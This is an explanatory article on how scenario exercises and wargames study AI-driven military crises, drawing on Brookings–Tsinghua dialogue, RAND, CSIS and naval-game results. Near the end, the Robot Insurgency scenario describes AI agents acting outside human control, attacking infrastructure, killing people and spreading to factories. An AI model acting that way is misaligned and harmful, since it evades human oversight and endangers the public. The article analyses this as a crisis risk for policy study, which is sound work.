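# Scenario-based simulation of AI-driven military crises and the futures it cannot foresee

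## What is an AI-driven military crisis, and why simulate one?

An AI-driven military crisis is a dangerous confrontation between states that begins or worsens because a military system containing artificial intelligence (AI) fails or is used. Armed forces already use AI to sift intelligence, recommend targets and steer drones. Governments have to decide which of these uses to restrain before they have a record of such crises to learn from. Scenario-based simulation is one way to study such crises without that record. Officials or researchers describe a plausible situation, and people, software or both play it out to see where it leads.

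One of the few publicly known near misses happened in spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. According to CNN's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a US special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and produced the false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format this as a standard intelligence report, and officers treated it like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board, with aircraft already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and found the error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds, citing the same sources, that similar errors had happened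 before. The sources are unnamed, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

The most important question is what China would have done after a boarding. Even if every detail of the case is right, nobody knows, because no boarding took place.

### The four phases of a crisis

A scheme for analysing such events comes from an exchange between American and Chinese specialists that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in November 2025. The lead author is Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings who works on military strategy and new technology, and three people replied to her: Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official; Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing; and Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director.

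All four belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and CISS have run since October 2019. Kahl heads the American delegation. Diplomats call this kind of meeting "Track II" because the participants are scholars and former officials who cannot commit their governments to anything. This is partly why the meetings are useful. R. David Edelman, a participant, points out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments can take up the ideas or disown them entirely, and that the talks rely on mutual interest without mutual trust. The dialogue had met 14 times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). In May 2026, the two countries' presidents agreed to open official talks on AI.

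Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a crisis (she calls it "AI-powered") into four phases:

1. **Initiation.** A military system containing AI fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not.
2. **Action.** Other states see the system do something.
3. **Effect.** The action harms civilians, infrastructure, armed forces or the natural environment.
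4. **Response.** The injured state limits the damage at home, fights the force it holds responsible, or retaliates.

If the response also relies on AI, it creates another chance for failure or provocation, and the sequence can start again at a higher level of violence. This is how Sisson explains escalation, which is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not.

She sorts possible sources of a crisis into three kinds of technical failure and four kinds of government use. The examples here are hypothetical and not hers.

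| Source of the crisis | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure: identifiable error in the AI model | Recognition software labels a fishing boat as a missile boat, and engineers trace the mistake to poor training images |
| Failure: unidentifiable error (Sisson includes "malicious AI") | An air-defence program rates an airliner as hostile, and nobody can reconstruct why |
| Failure: unintentional distortion of signals by nature | A solar storm corrupts the satellite data that feed a missile-warning model |
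| Use: intentional disruption | A state uses AI-controlled transmitters to flood a rival's radar with false echoes |
| Use: intentional destruction | A state sends a drone swarm to destroy a coastal radar station |
| Use: accidental or unauthorised disruption | An AI cyber tool spreads beyond its target and shuts down a third country's military communications |
| Use: accidental or unauthorised destruction | A patrol drone fires on a warship when its orders were only to follow it |

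The incident with the Chinese ship fits this scheme only in part. The initiation is clear enough, since officials could identify the chatbot's error once they looked. But Sisson assumes that other states will see a failure as an action by an AI-enabled platform, such as a drone or a missile battery. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen American troops on the ship but no sign that AI was involved.

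*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI can enter a decision to use force. A system may act by itself, as when an automated defence responds to a cyberattack, or it may support a human decision-maker with assessments, predictions or recommendations. Sisson's phases describe the automated defence well. With decision support, however, a system's mistake becomes visible only after a person acts on it, and a foreign government has little chance of telling that mistake from human policy.

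Sisson concedes that the model simplifies. She wants it to give the two countries something orderly to discuss, and she writes in her closing comment that its purpose is not to prove or predict.

### How AI could make a crisis worse

The term "military AI" covers many kinds of system. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a survey of these systems, warns against applying criticisms of one kind to all the others. For example, a chatbot that summarises intercepts and a drone that steers itself fail in different ways. Still, five mechanisms recur in the literature.

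The simplest is error, and its best-known precedent is older than modern AI. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles when it had detected only sunlight reflecting off clouds. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declined to report the alert as a confirmed strike, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more.

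Petrov later said that nobody would have objected had he passed the alarm up the chain of command. His remark points to a further danger, misplaced trust in machine advice. Psychologists call the tendency to accept what a computer produces "automation bias". Erskine and Miller expect it to grow as AI systems come to seem more human, because leaders may mistake fluent output for considered judgement. Requiring a person to approve every decision does not remove the problem. Sun observes that in many systems nominally under human control, the person's role has shrunk to formal approval, with little chance to intervene.

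AI can also speed up military decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. A commander could use the time saved to think, but the Global Challenges Foundation (2025) expects the window for human judgement to shrink as each side's faster reactions push its adversaries to match them. One of CNN's sources was also pessimistic, saying that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Whether commanders end up with more time to think or less probably depends on whether they believe the other side will wait.

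False information can start a crisis even when every machine works as designed. On 9 November 1979, a missile-attack scenario recorded for an exercise went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American air-defence command, and fighter aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article warns that one invented event could pass through several AI assistants, lose its exercise label, and reach an officer as three reports that seem to confirm one another. Forgery is a related danger, and Kahl is concerned about synthetic media in the channels that the two governments would use to calm a crisis.

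The last mechanism is the misread signal, since an accident can look like an attack. Kahl notes that it is hard to tell from outside whether a drone or satellite contains AI software, and Sun adds that many missiles and bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Xiao relates this to the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers the channel a step in the right direction but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that an incident was not a deliberate attack.

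None of this proves that AI makes crises worse on balance. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that some analysts expect it to have stabilising effects, even in nuclear affairs. They concentrate on the dangers because the possible disaster is so large.

### Three ways to set priorities

There are seven sources of crisis and many kinds of system, so governments cannot negotiate about everything at once. Sisson sets out three ways to decide what to negotiate first.

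One way to rank possible crises is by risk in the technical sense, the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its harm. Suppose that analysts judge a failure in nuclear command to be a thousand times as harmful as a failure in a surveillance drone. The nuclear failure then ranks higher only if it is more than a thousandth as likely as the drone failure, and nobody currently knows whether it is. Sisson writes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-driven military crisis, or even of any broad category of them. Sun goes further and calls the probability incalculable because of the lack of data on real AI failures in military settings.

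To estimate an error rate from the ship incident, an analyst would need to know how many AI-assisted intelligence reports circulated in the same period, how many of them were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones nobody caught. Armed forces do not publish such figures and may not collect them. The rate would also go out of date quickly, because the models and the number of people using them change. More than 1.3 million American defence personnel had used the department's own platform, GenAI.mil, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Even a reliable error rate would not give the rate of crises, which also depends on how the other state reacts. Political scientists have coded the moves made in 475 past international crises, but hardly any of those involved AI. Some of the missing data could become available with time, and Sun proposes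 systematic logs of AI errors partly for that reason.

Sisson's next method, scenario counting, avoids probabilities. Analysts list the foreseeable scenarios in which each category of system (surveillance, command and control, cyber operations) leads to a crisis, and they give more weight to the categories with more scenarios. She acknowledges that the weights are incomplete approximations because nobody can foresee every scenario.

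The remaining method looks at maturity, or how soon a technology will be ready for military use. It directs attention to systems about to enter service, but it depends on predictions about product development that analysts must keep revising. Sun objects that an "immature" technology may suddenly come into use.

Sisson finds no basis for trusting one of these methods more than another. Sun replies that scenario-based simulations are "more feasible" than calculating probabilities but "vulnerable to incompleteness", and considers the maturity method perhaps the most practical of all. Sun recommends a mixture that prioritizes near-term technologies and monitors the rest, so the endorsement of simulation is modest. Sun also shifts the subject slightly, from counting scenarios, as Sisson had proposed, to simulating them. Counting produces a weight for each category of system, but it doesn't show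 how a crisis would unfold or where someone could have stopped it, which simulation can.

The dialogue has tried this on a small scale. At its November 2025 meeting in Dubai, participants worked through scenario exercises on threats from non-state actors and on inconsistent behaviour by AI systems, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

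### Scenarios, exercises, wargames and forecasts

A scenario is only a description of a situation or course of events that could plausibly happen. For example, a scenario could be that, in the middle of a war, an American intelligence report wrongly states that a Chinese freighter is carrying nuclear components. The kind of simulation depends on how organisers use this description.

In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles such as the defence secretary, the admiral at the scene and the ambassador in Beijing, and talk through their responses as an organiser feeds them news. In a wargame, players follow rules and their decisions have consequences. If another team plays China, for example, each side's decisions change the situation the other faces next. In a computer simulation, software makes the decisions, works out their results, or does both, so researchers can run the same crisis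 hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

Games also differ in purpose. Some teach, some explore, and others are analytic, which means that their designers control the variables, repeat the game often enough for statistical analysis and test a specific hypothesis. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a War on the Rocks essay by wargame designers, argues that most of the self-described analytic games its authors reviewed fall short of that standard, usually because each run costs so much that the game is run only a few times.

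Repeating a simulation does not show how likely its outcomes are in reality. If six teams out of ten order the boarding, it does not follow that a real government would do so 60 percent of the time. The figure applies only to those players, under those rules, after organisers had decided that the false report would exist and would reach them. It gives no information about how often such reports arise. A simulation can show that a course of events is possible, and sometimes how it would come about. Forecasting how likely it is would require data that people lack, which is why they turned to simulation.

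For some decisions, it is enough to know that a danger is possible. The checks that ended the false alarm of 1979 were worth having whether such alarms came once a year or once a century, because checking takes little effort compared with the harm of a mistaken war. Choosing between two expensive safeguards is harder because it requires at least a rough idea of which danger is more likely or worse, and a list of scenarios, however vivid, does not provide that.

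## How does an exercise turn a scenario into a crisis path?

A scenario describes only a situation. To learn how that situation could lead to war, or away from it, organisers need a crisis path, which is one sequence of causes, actions, effects and responses that runs from an initial event to an outcome. The players supply part of the sequence through their decisions, and the organisers supply the rest before play begins. Readers of the results need to know which parts each group supplied.

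The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* lists eleven steps for designing a game to answer a research question, and the scenario comes sixth. By then the designers should have settled the question, who will use the answer, which variables matter, how to examine them and what data to collect. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from the British military's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, likewise says that the data analysts need should drive the design. If designers start with a gripping story instead, the players will discuss whatever the story happens to contain.

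### From a question to four worlds

Broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while narrow ones tend to produce specific hypotheses, according to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, chose a very broad question for a workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025: how would AI in nuclear command, control and communications change deterrence and strategic stability over the next five years? More than 60 people took part, including serving officials responsible for these systems and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, according to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025).

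The workshop's exercise booklet, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, describes four hypothetical worlds. The designers based them on two "critical uncertainties": how far states will build AI into nuclear command, and what international norms and agreements will govern it.

| World | AI in nuclear command | International norms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread, but only humans can order a launch and AI may not alter or recommend target lists | Almost all nuclear-armed states sign a declaration begun by the United States and China |
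| AI Arms Race | Spreads fast; software updates target lists in real time | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Limited to support work such as logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting measures, which are hard to verify |
| Asymmetric Instability | The United States and China hold back; Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not | Efforts at agreement fail because the second group will not cooperate |

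Two uncertainties with two values each give four combinations, and the first three worlds cover three of them. The fourth would be a world with little AI in nuclear command and no norms against it. IST instead wrote a world of uneven adoption, which is probably a better subject for discussion. But the set therefore has no world in which AI stays out of nuclear command without any agreement, because nobody trusts it enough.

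Participants, who had been asked not to "fight the scenario", then worked backwards from each world. They were asked to identify the eight to ten main decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 for it to emerge. The descriptions already contain some of these. In the AI Stability Zone, for example, leaders cooperate because AI errors have nearly caused nuclear disasters over Ukraine and Taiwan. Participants were also asked what was missing from the world, which feedback loops could make it more dangerous, and how non-state groups could influence it. The groups also considered what each world would mean for attack warning, targeting and the advice commanders receive.

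Working backwards helps identify points where a government could still change course, but it is a poor way to judge likelihood because a chain of believable steps can be improbable as a whole. If a world requires eight events, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent.

A Canadian workshop two weeks earlier used three variables instead of two. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists them as the rate of AI progress (five possibilities), the degree of human control over AI, and the number of leading developers (many, several or one). Even with only two degrees of control, this makes 30 combinations. The workshop discussed five of them, chosen by the organisers to highlight neglected risks, and three of those involve superintelligent AI. Setting priorities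 by counting these scenarios, as Sisson's second method does, would reflect the organisers' interests as well as the dangers.

To get a crisis path from either set of worlds, designers have to put particular people in one of those worlds on a particular day. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes the IST workshop as a structured tabletop exercise and distinguishes it from experimental wargaming. The workshop's booklet consists of worlds and questions, with no opposing teams whose decisions change each other's situation.

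### The people and the machine

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) includes the script for a game about a naval confrontation near Taiwan, which shows how much depends on this step. Teams of national security experts play six senior American officials who advise the president. Nobody plays the president or China. The players plan for seven days, with the American forces already in the region and three presidential priorities in order of importance: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. A team that risks a wider conflict to save sailors is therefore following its instructions, so it would be a mistake to read that choice as a sign of the players' own aggressiveness.

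The AI in this game exists only as a description in a briefing. It is a ship-defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself, and according to the briefing, full autonomy raises combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent. Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 95 to 99 percent of the time in tests, while others read 70 to 85 percent. The players decide how much freedom to give the system, but they never see it assess a threat. The design can therefore show how people respond to a reputation for accuracy, but not whether automation bias would lead them to accept a particular wrong answer while operating the system.

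Other designers have put AI elsewhere in the game:

- In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, AI appears as an intelligence estimate of how far a rival state has adopted it.
- Rautenbach suggests comparing games with and without an AI adviser, which would let researchers watch people use its recommendations.
- The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on a November 2025 game with NATO defence attachés in which an AI system played the hostile state.
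- Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), has language models play both sides of a nuclear crisis.

These designs test different things, even when their titles all mention AI and escalation. Researchers cannot use a game between two language models to study how a machine might mislead a human, because no human takes part. If human players only receive a briefing about AI, the game cannot show a machine doing something its designers did not expect.

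### Moves, injects and adjudication

Once play starts, the path depends on how players can move. In Payne's game, both sides choose at the same time, and each announces an intention that may differ from what it does. If they took turns, the second player would always be reacting to a known action, and the game would lose one of the ways leaders misjudge each other. CSIS gave its players a menu of 24 responses, from which they first picked three. A menu makes it easy to compare players, but they cannot choose a response that the designers did not think of.

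Organisers also introduce injects, which are new information or events. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a small crisis simulation that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran at a symposium in Washington, two days before its workshop on nuclear command. Participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They began with ambiguous intelligence about an AI company that might have lost control of a system. During play, the organisers added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to human-level AI. These injects pushed the players towards an international crisis, however they had interpreted the first intelligence.

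Some designers fix the main events completely. In the CSIS game, the players run a country called Green, whose ally has a territorial dispute with a rival called Purple. The players do not know that the designers have written all of Purple's moves in advance. Purple attacks the ally in the second round and Green in the third, whatever Green does. Wargamers call this a "1.5-sided" design. The game by Lamparth and colleagues is similar. The teams advise the president, who authorises the AI weapon whatever they say, and it fires on Chinese boats and kills people on board. China then either seeks to escalate or tries to keep the status quo, and the designers randomly assign each team one of these two responses.

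Because a team's first decisions can't change what it meets later, researchers can fairly compare all the teams that face the same version of events. The drawback is that they can't learn from this game whether keeping a human in charge of firing would have prevented the deaths, since the boats come under fire in every run. The UK Ministry of Defence, which has in mind games where choices should matter, tells designers who use lists of events to avoid scripting the story in advance.

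When events are not fixed in advance, someone has to adjudicate, or decide what results from a move. Suppose a player orders a warning shot. Under free adjudication, an experienced umpire decides where the shell lands. Under rigid adjudication, the umpire follows a rule, such as rolling a die and looking up the result in a table. Semi-rigid adjudication also uses a rule, but the umpire can overrule the result. Under consensual adjudication, the players and umpires agree on a result. NATO planners in Afghanistan used the semi-rigid method in 2011, when a computer model calculated the results of month-long turns and a human team could change them.

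Umpires sometimes moderate extreme results to keep a game on course. The ministry cautions that this can hide how vulnerable a plan is to chance. This would be a serious problem in a game about accidental crises. For example, if an umpire thinks it unrealistic for a warning shot to hit a fuel lorry and rules that it lands in a field, the ruling removes the kind of accident the game was supposed to examine.

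### What the organisers write down

*The Structure of Wargaming*, a US Air Force guide from Air University, says the record should state what players did, why they did it and what resulted. The reasons are the hardest part to capture. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, has found that American records from the 1960s often contain word-for-word notes, while later ones are usually polished summaries. Wargames stopped using stenographers, and sponsors now read the reports, so embarrassing remarks are unlikely to be included. Losing them makes it harder to learn how a crisis got out of hand, because an outburst may explain a decision better than the official rationale does.

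After play, the organisers hold a debriefing where the players explain their reasoning. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider this essential and note that much of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in how and why people decided. Because people tend to give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time, notes taken during the game are a useful check. Designers should also record their own decisions and assumptions, since a later reader may otherwise mistake something the organisers scripted for something the players did.

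### A constructed example: the convoy at the border

Sun, in the reply to Sisson, suggested unintended escalation along land borders as a focus for joint exercises. In an invented example, Country A watches a mountain border with cameras and an AI model that classifies vehicles. One evening, Country B sends a convoy carrying water pipes to a remote outpost. The model labels the lorries as mobile rocket launchers, and three decisions follow.

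| Decision | Who decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's border commander | Wait for a drone to take a second look, or report the launchers as confirmed |
| 2 | A's defence minister | Telephone B, move artillery forward, or fire on the convoy |
| 3 | B's government | Keep its forces where they are, or send tanks to the border |

The organisers have decided in advance that cloud will hide the convoy from the drone, so waiting would take an hour without resolving anything, and the minister would still have to decide. In Sisson's scheme, the wrong label is the initiation, the minister's choice leads to the action that B sees, any resulting harm is the effect, and B's decision is the response.

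With two, three and two options, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible paths, and one run of the game follows one of them. If the commander reports the launchers as confirmed, the minister moves artillery forward and B sends tanks, the organisers get a detailed account of how a software error led two armies to face each other across a border. But they learn nothing directly about the other eleven paths, including all four that contain a telephone call.

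More runs reveal more paths, but slowly, because players often repeat paths that others have taken. If all 12 paths were equally likely, it would take about 37 runs on average to see each one at least once. It would take longer with real players, because they prefer some options to others. A fourth decision with three options would raise the number of paths to 36. The table also leaves out the option of a commander radioing the officer on the other side of the border.

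An exploratory game is meant to find possibilities, so its organisers would use the table loosely or not at all. They would let the commander improvise, and they would change several things between runs and spend much of the debriefing on why the players acted as they did. One run can be enough to discover a weakness. For example, the organisers might notice that the alert reached the minister without the photograph the model had based it on, which would be worth fixing even if it would rarely matter.

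Suppose instead that the organisers want to know whether the wording of the alert makes a difference. For the second run, they change the text on the screen from "rocket launchers" to "rocket launchers, 70 percent confidence" and keep the rest of the script the same. A new team plays, and its commander waits for the drone.

The second run produced a path that the first did not. If the second commander says in the debriefing that they waited because of the number, the organisers also have a hypothesis about the cause, but not yet evidence for it, because this commander is a different person from the first and might have waited anyway. If the number had no effect and half of all commanders waited whatever the screen showed, the first commander would report and the second would wait in a quarter of such pairs of runs (½ × ½), making a useless number look effective. Bringing back the first team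 would not solve the problem, because its players already know about the water pipes.

### Many runs, one change

Experimental games, a form of the analytic game, deal with this by repeating the comparison many times with only one thing changed. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) adds that designers should assign players to conditions at random, record actions in a form that needs little interpretation, and avoid hinting at the result they expect.

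For the border game, the organisers might recruit 40 teams and show the confidence figure to a random half. Suppose 15 of the 20 commanders who see the figure wait, compared with 6 of the 20 who don't see it. If the figure made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in a hundred such experiments. The organisers could reasonably conclude that the figure made commanders in this game more likely to wait, but not that waiting prevents wars, because in the game the cloud never lifts and the second look always fails. They also wouldn't know how commanders would respond to a figure of 95 percent.

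Running a game many times usually requires making it simpler. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions built SIGNAL to study escalation between nuclear-armed states. The game takes place on a map of three invented countries, and thousands of people have played it in hundreds of games. The online version logs every action and chat message automatically, whereas note-takers at the board version can miss some of what players say. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that they had to trade realism for simplicity. SIGNAL lacks the battlefield detail of a tactical wargame and the discussions with professional policymakers that a seminar game can provide.

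CSIS instead used just 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security. It assigned them at random to groups whose information differed only in the estimate of the rival's AI. With about 15 people in each group, a standard test would probably detect a difference in a yes-or-no choice only if it were very large, roughly one player in four against three in four. A game of that size could easily miss a moderate effect of AI on how people handle a crisis.

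## What have exercises with human players shown?

Several organisations have published the results of exercises in which people with national security experience respond to invented crises involving AI. The results are easy to misread because the organisers often write a game's most dramatic event in advance. In the naval game by Lamparth and colleagues, an American ship's AI system kills Chinese fishermen in every run, so the results are the players' recommendations before the shooting and their responses to it, not the deaths themselves.

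RAND, an American research organisation, reported an early game of this kind in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The Green and Purple game by CSIS and the naval game followed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. In the newest game, from CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026), members of Congress played against an AI system representing China.

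| Exercise | Date | Scale | What the AI was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Reported in 2020 | One game | Weapons with adjustable autonomy |
| Green and Purple | Early 2023 | Two games, 29 players | An intelligence estimate of a rival's AI |
| Taiwan Strait naval game | Reported in 2024 | 48 teams, 214 players | A ship-defence system described in a briefing |
| Robot Insurgency | Spring 2025 | Four runs, 50 participants | Uncontrolled software agents attacking infrastructure |
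| Red Kraken | 21 July 2026 | One game, members of two House committees | The opposing player, and some of the targets |

### Weapons that send a message

In RAND's early game, players chose how much their weapons could do without a human. They changed these settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment.

The reasoning behind such a message dates from the Cold War. Keating (2026), in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, explains it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Keating also describes a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy programs American ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crosses the blockade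 and tells Moscow that they will not wait for his order. The threat would have been easier to believe because Kennedy could not back down. But if a Soviet captain had crossed the line by mistake, nobody could have stopped the ships from firing.

In RAND's exercise, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers attribute this risk partly to speed and partly to the difference between machine decision-making and human understanding. They expect machines to be worse than people at reading deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

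The finding about signals is more informative because it came from how players chose to use the settings, while the finding about speed depends more on the game's design. In a game with hypothetical weapons, the rules or the umpires determine how quickly a machine reacts and what provokes it, and different assumptions could have produced a slower war or no war. RAND calls the work exploratory, and a single game can show only that this kind of escalation is conceivable.

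### The naval game near Taiwan

In the game by Lamparth and colleagues, teams advising the American president first choose one or more of seven orders for the ships. The orders range from having the crews hold fire whatever happens to letting the AI pick targets and fire by itself. In between, the AI can pick a target and leave the firing to a person, or people can pick the target and fire.

The researchers randomly varied what teams were told about the weapon's accuracy in tests and its crew's training. Some teams read that the crew had mostly had computer-based instruction, and others that it had trained under stress in conditions much like the current crisis. Neither accuracy nor training had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended.

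That is surprising if the players were weighing the machine's reliability, since the less accurate version misjudged at least three times as many threats. But with only 48 teams, the experiment could easily miss a difference smaller than that between about 30% and 70% of teams. An earlier version of the study by Lamparth and colleagues, with 107 players in 21 teams, found a tendency for accuracy to matter, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers reported no effect in the larger sample. A moderate effect may still exist, but the early tendency is too weak a basis for policy.

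In the second part, after the shooting, the researchers varied China's behaviour, and it did change what the teams recommended.

The two versions of China differ in several ways at once. In one, American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is right to take Taiwan, and Beijing declares the seas around the island its internal waters and claims control of flights. In the other, Beijing expresses outrage but calls for calm, announces military exercises, and withdraws its militia and coast guard from around the American ships. Advisers would probably respond differently to the two, but the experiment can't show which of these differences affected their responses.

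Teams were also fairly consistent. Of those that took aggressive actions in the first part, 94 percent took aggressive actions in the second, compared with 65 percent of those that began with de-escalatory ones. The margins of error are wide (roughly 50 to 78 percent for the second figure), and the researchers define "aggressive" broadly. They count 12 of the 14 options in the second part as aggressive, including intelligence-gathering and preserving the status quo, and only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only for comparisons. The figures therefore suggest that a team's first stance tends to persist, but they do not show that most teams wanted to escalate.

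### Playing the Chinese side

Keating took part in a later version of this game in Washington in autumn 2025, in which congressional staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese generals. They had to advise Xi on a similar defence system, which had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group recommended switching it on but requiring a human order before it fired, an arrangement known as keeping a human in the loop. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

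A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of its crew. Keating writes of the group, "Not cautious enough, as it turned out." That lesson is misleading, because a more cautious group would probably have met the same disaster. The organisers scripted the shooting in the American version, and the Chinese version seems to work the same way.

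The organisers also wrote much of the pressure to switch the system on into the scenario. The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, the briefing for the American version, describes crews with too much to do, existing defences that cannot respond fast enough, and commanders struggling to interpret the rules for opening fire. The admiral at the scene has already asked for permission to use the AI. In a podcast interview, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating calls it disconcerting that a complicated crisis creates such a strong incentive to hand some of the thinking to a machine. The game illustrates that incentive, but the briefing had given the players several reasons to feel it.

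The players chose to accept help with aiming but keep the decision to fire, even though the briefing in the American version promises that full autonomy will improve combat effectiveness. Keating explains this by arguing that people regard automation itself as escalation, because a government that gives up some of its control appears to be making a threat. Outside the game, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, similarly told Keating that if North Korea decided to automate nuclear launches, it would justify a much more aggressive American posture.

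The groups' choice may be less reassuring than it seems. It is easy to insist on a human in the loop in a conference room, where nobody has to judge a radar contact in ten seconds or will die if the judgement comes too late. The players were also setting a policy, whereas automation bias affects the person who later has to apply it. Keating became more critical of the arrangement after CNN reported the near-boarding of the Chinese ship. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), published in October, uses the case as an example of how little reassurance a human in the loop may offer.

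### When the rival's AI is unknown

In the CSIS experiment, half the players knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, and the other half knew only that Purple had some AI. CSIS expected the two groups to behave differently if AI made states more prone to escalate.

The groups behaved similarly for most of the game. In the first round, more than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy with military moves, and nobody relied on one kind alone. The groups did not differ significantly in how forceful their responses were, which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

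The players' discussions contained more about AI than the statistics did. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the area, and both worried about how Purple's automated warning systems would interpret them. Some players thought cutting Purple's communications was dangerous, because its AI models would then work from old information and might give its leaders even worse advice. Players who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking the systems that supported its leaders' decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to think. Those who did not know about it preferred to attack Purple's weapons.

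The one significant difference appeared in the third round, after Purple had hit Green's satellites, warning radars, airfields and ports. Players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes, hoping to leave a way out. The others chose a stronger conventional attack, arguing that escalating now would prevent something worse later. CSIS infers that a state may hit harder when it cannot tell what its rival's algorithms can do.

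This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge made no difference and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in six independent tests would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The players within each group had also talked to one another, and one persuasive colonel can sway a whole group. A standard test that treats their answers as independent would overstate the evidence.

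CSIS concludes more broadly that AI is not inherently escalatory, based on the differences it did not find between the groups. The design can't support this conclusion because Purple has AI in both versions. The experiment compares players who know about a rival's AI with players who don't, and no group faces a rival without AI. CSIS recommends adding such a group in future games. Purple's attacks were scripted, so the fact that both groups ended up at war is not evidence about AI's effects either.

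### Who is to blame?

RAND's "Day After" exercises are much looser. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours, without preparation, playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator, acting as the national security adviser, leads them through a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND assumes that governments will probably make much of their AGI policy in response to crises, so they should practise responding to them.

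In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack of unknown origin takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. When the committee meets again one week later in the story, it learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they do not communicate. The scenario is broader than an AI-driven military crisis because it doesn't require any military system to fail. It becomes a confrontation between states if one government wrongly blames another.

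All four groups spent the first part trying to work out who was responsible, and Smith and colleagues found that the answer determined everything else:

- If China had done it, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
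- If an AI agent was acting by itself, they wanted to work with China immediately to shut it out of networks.

A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

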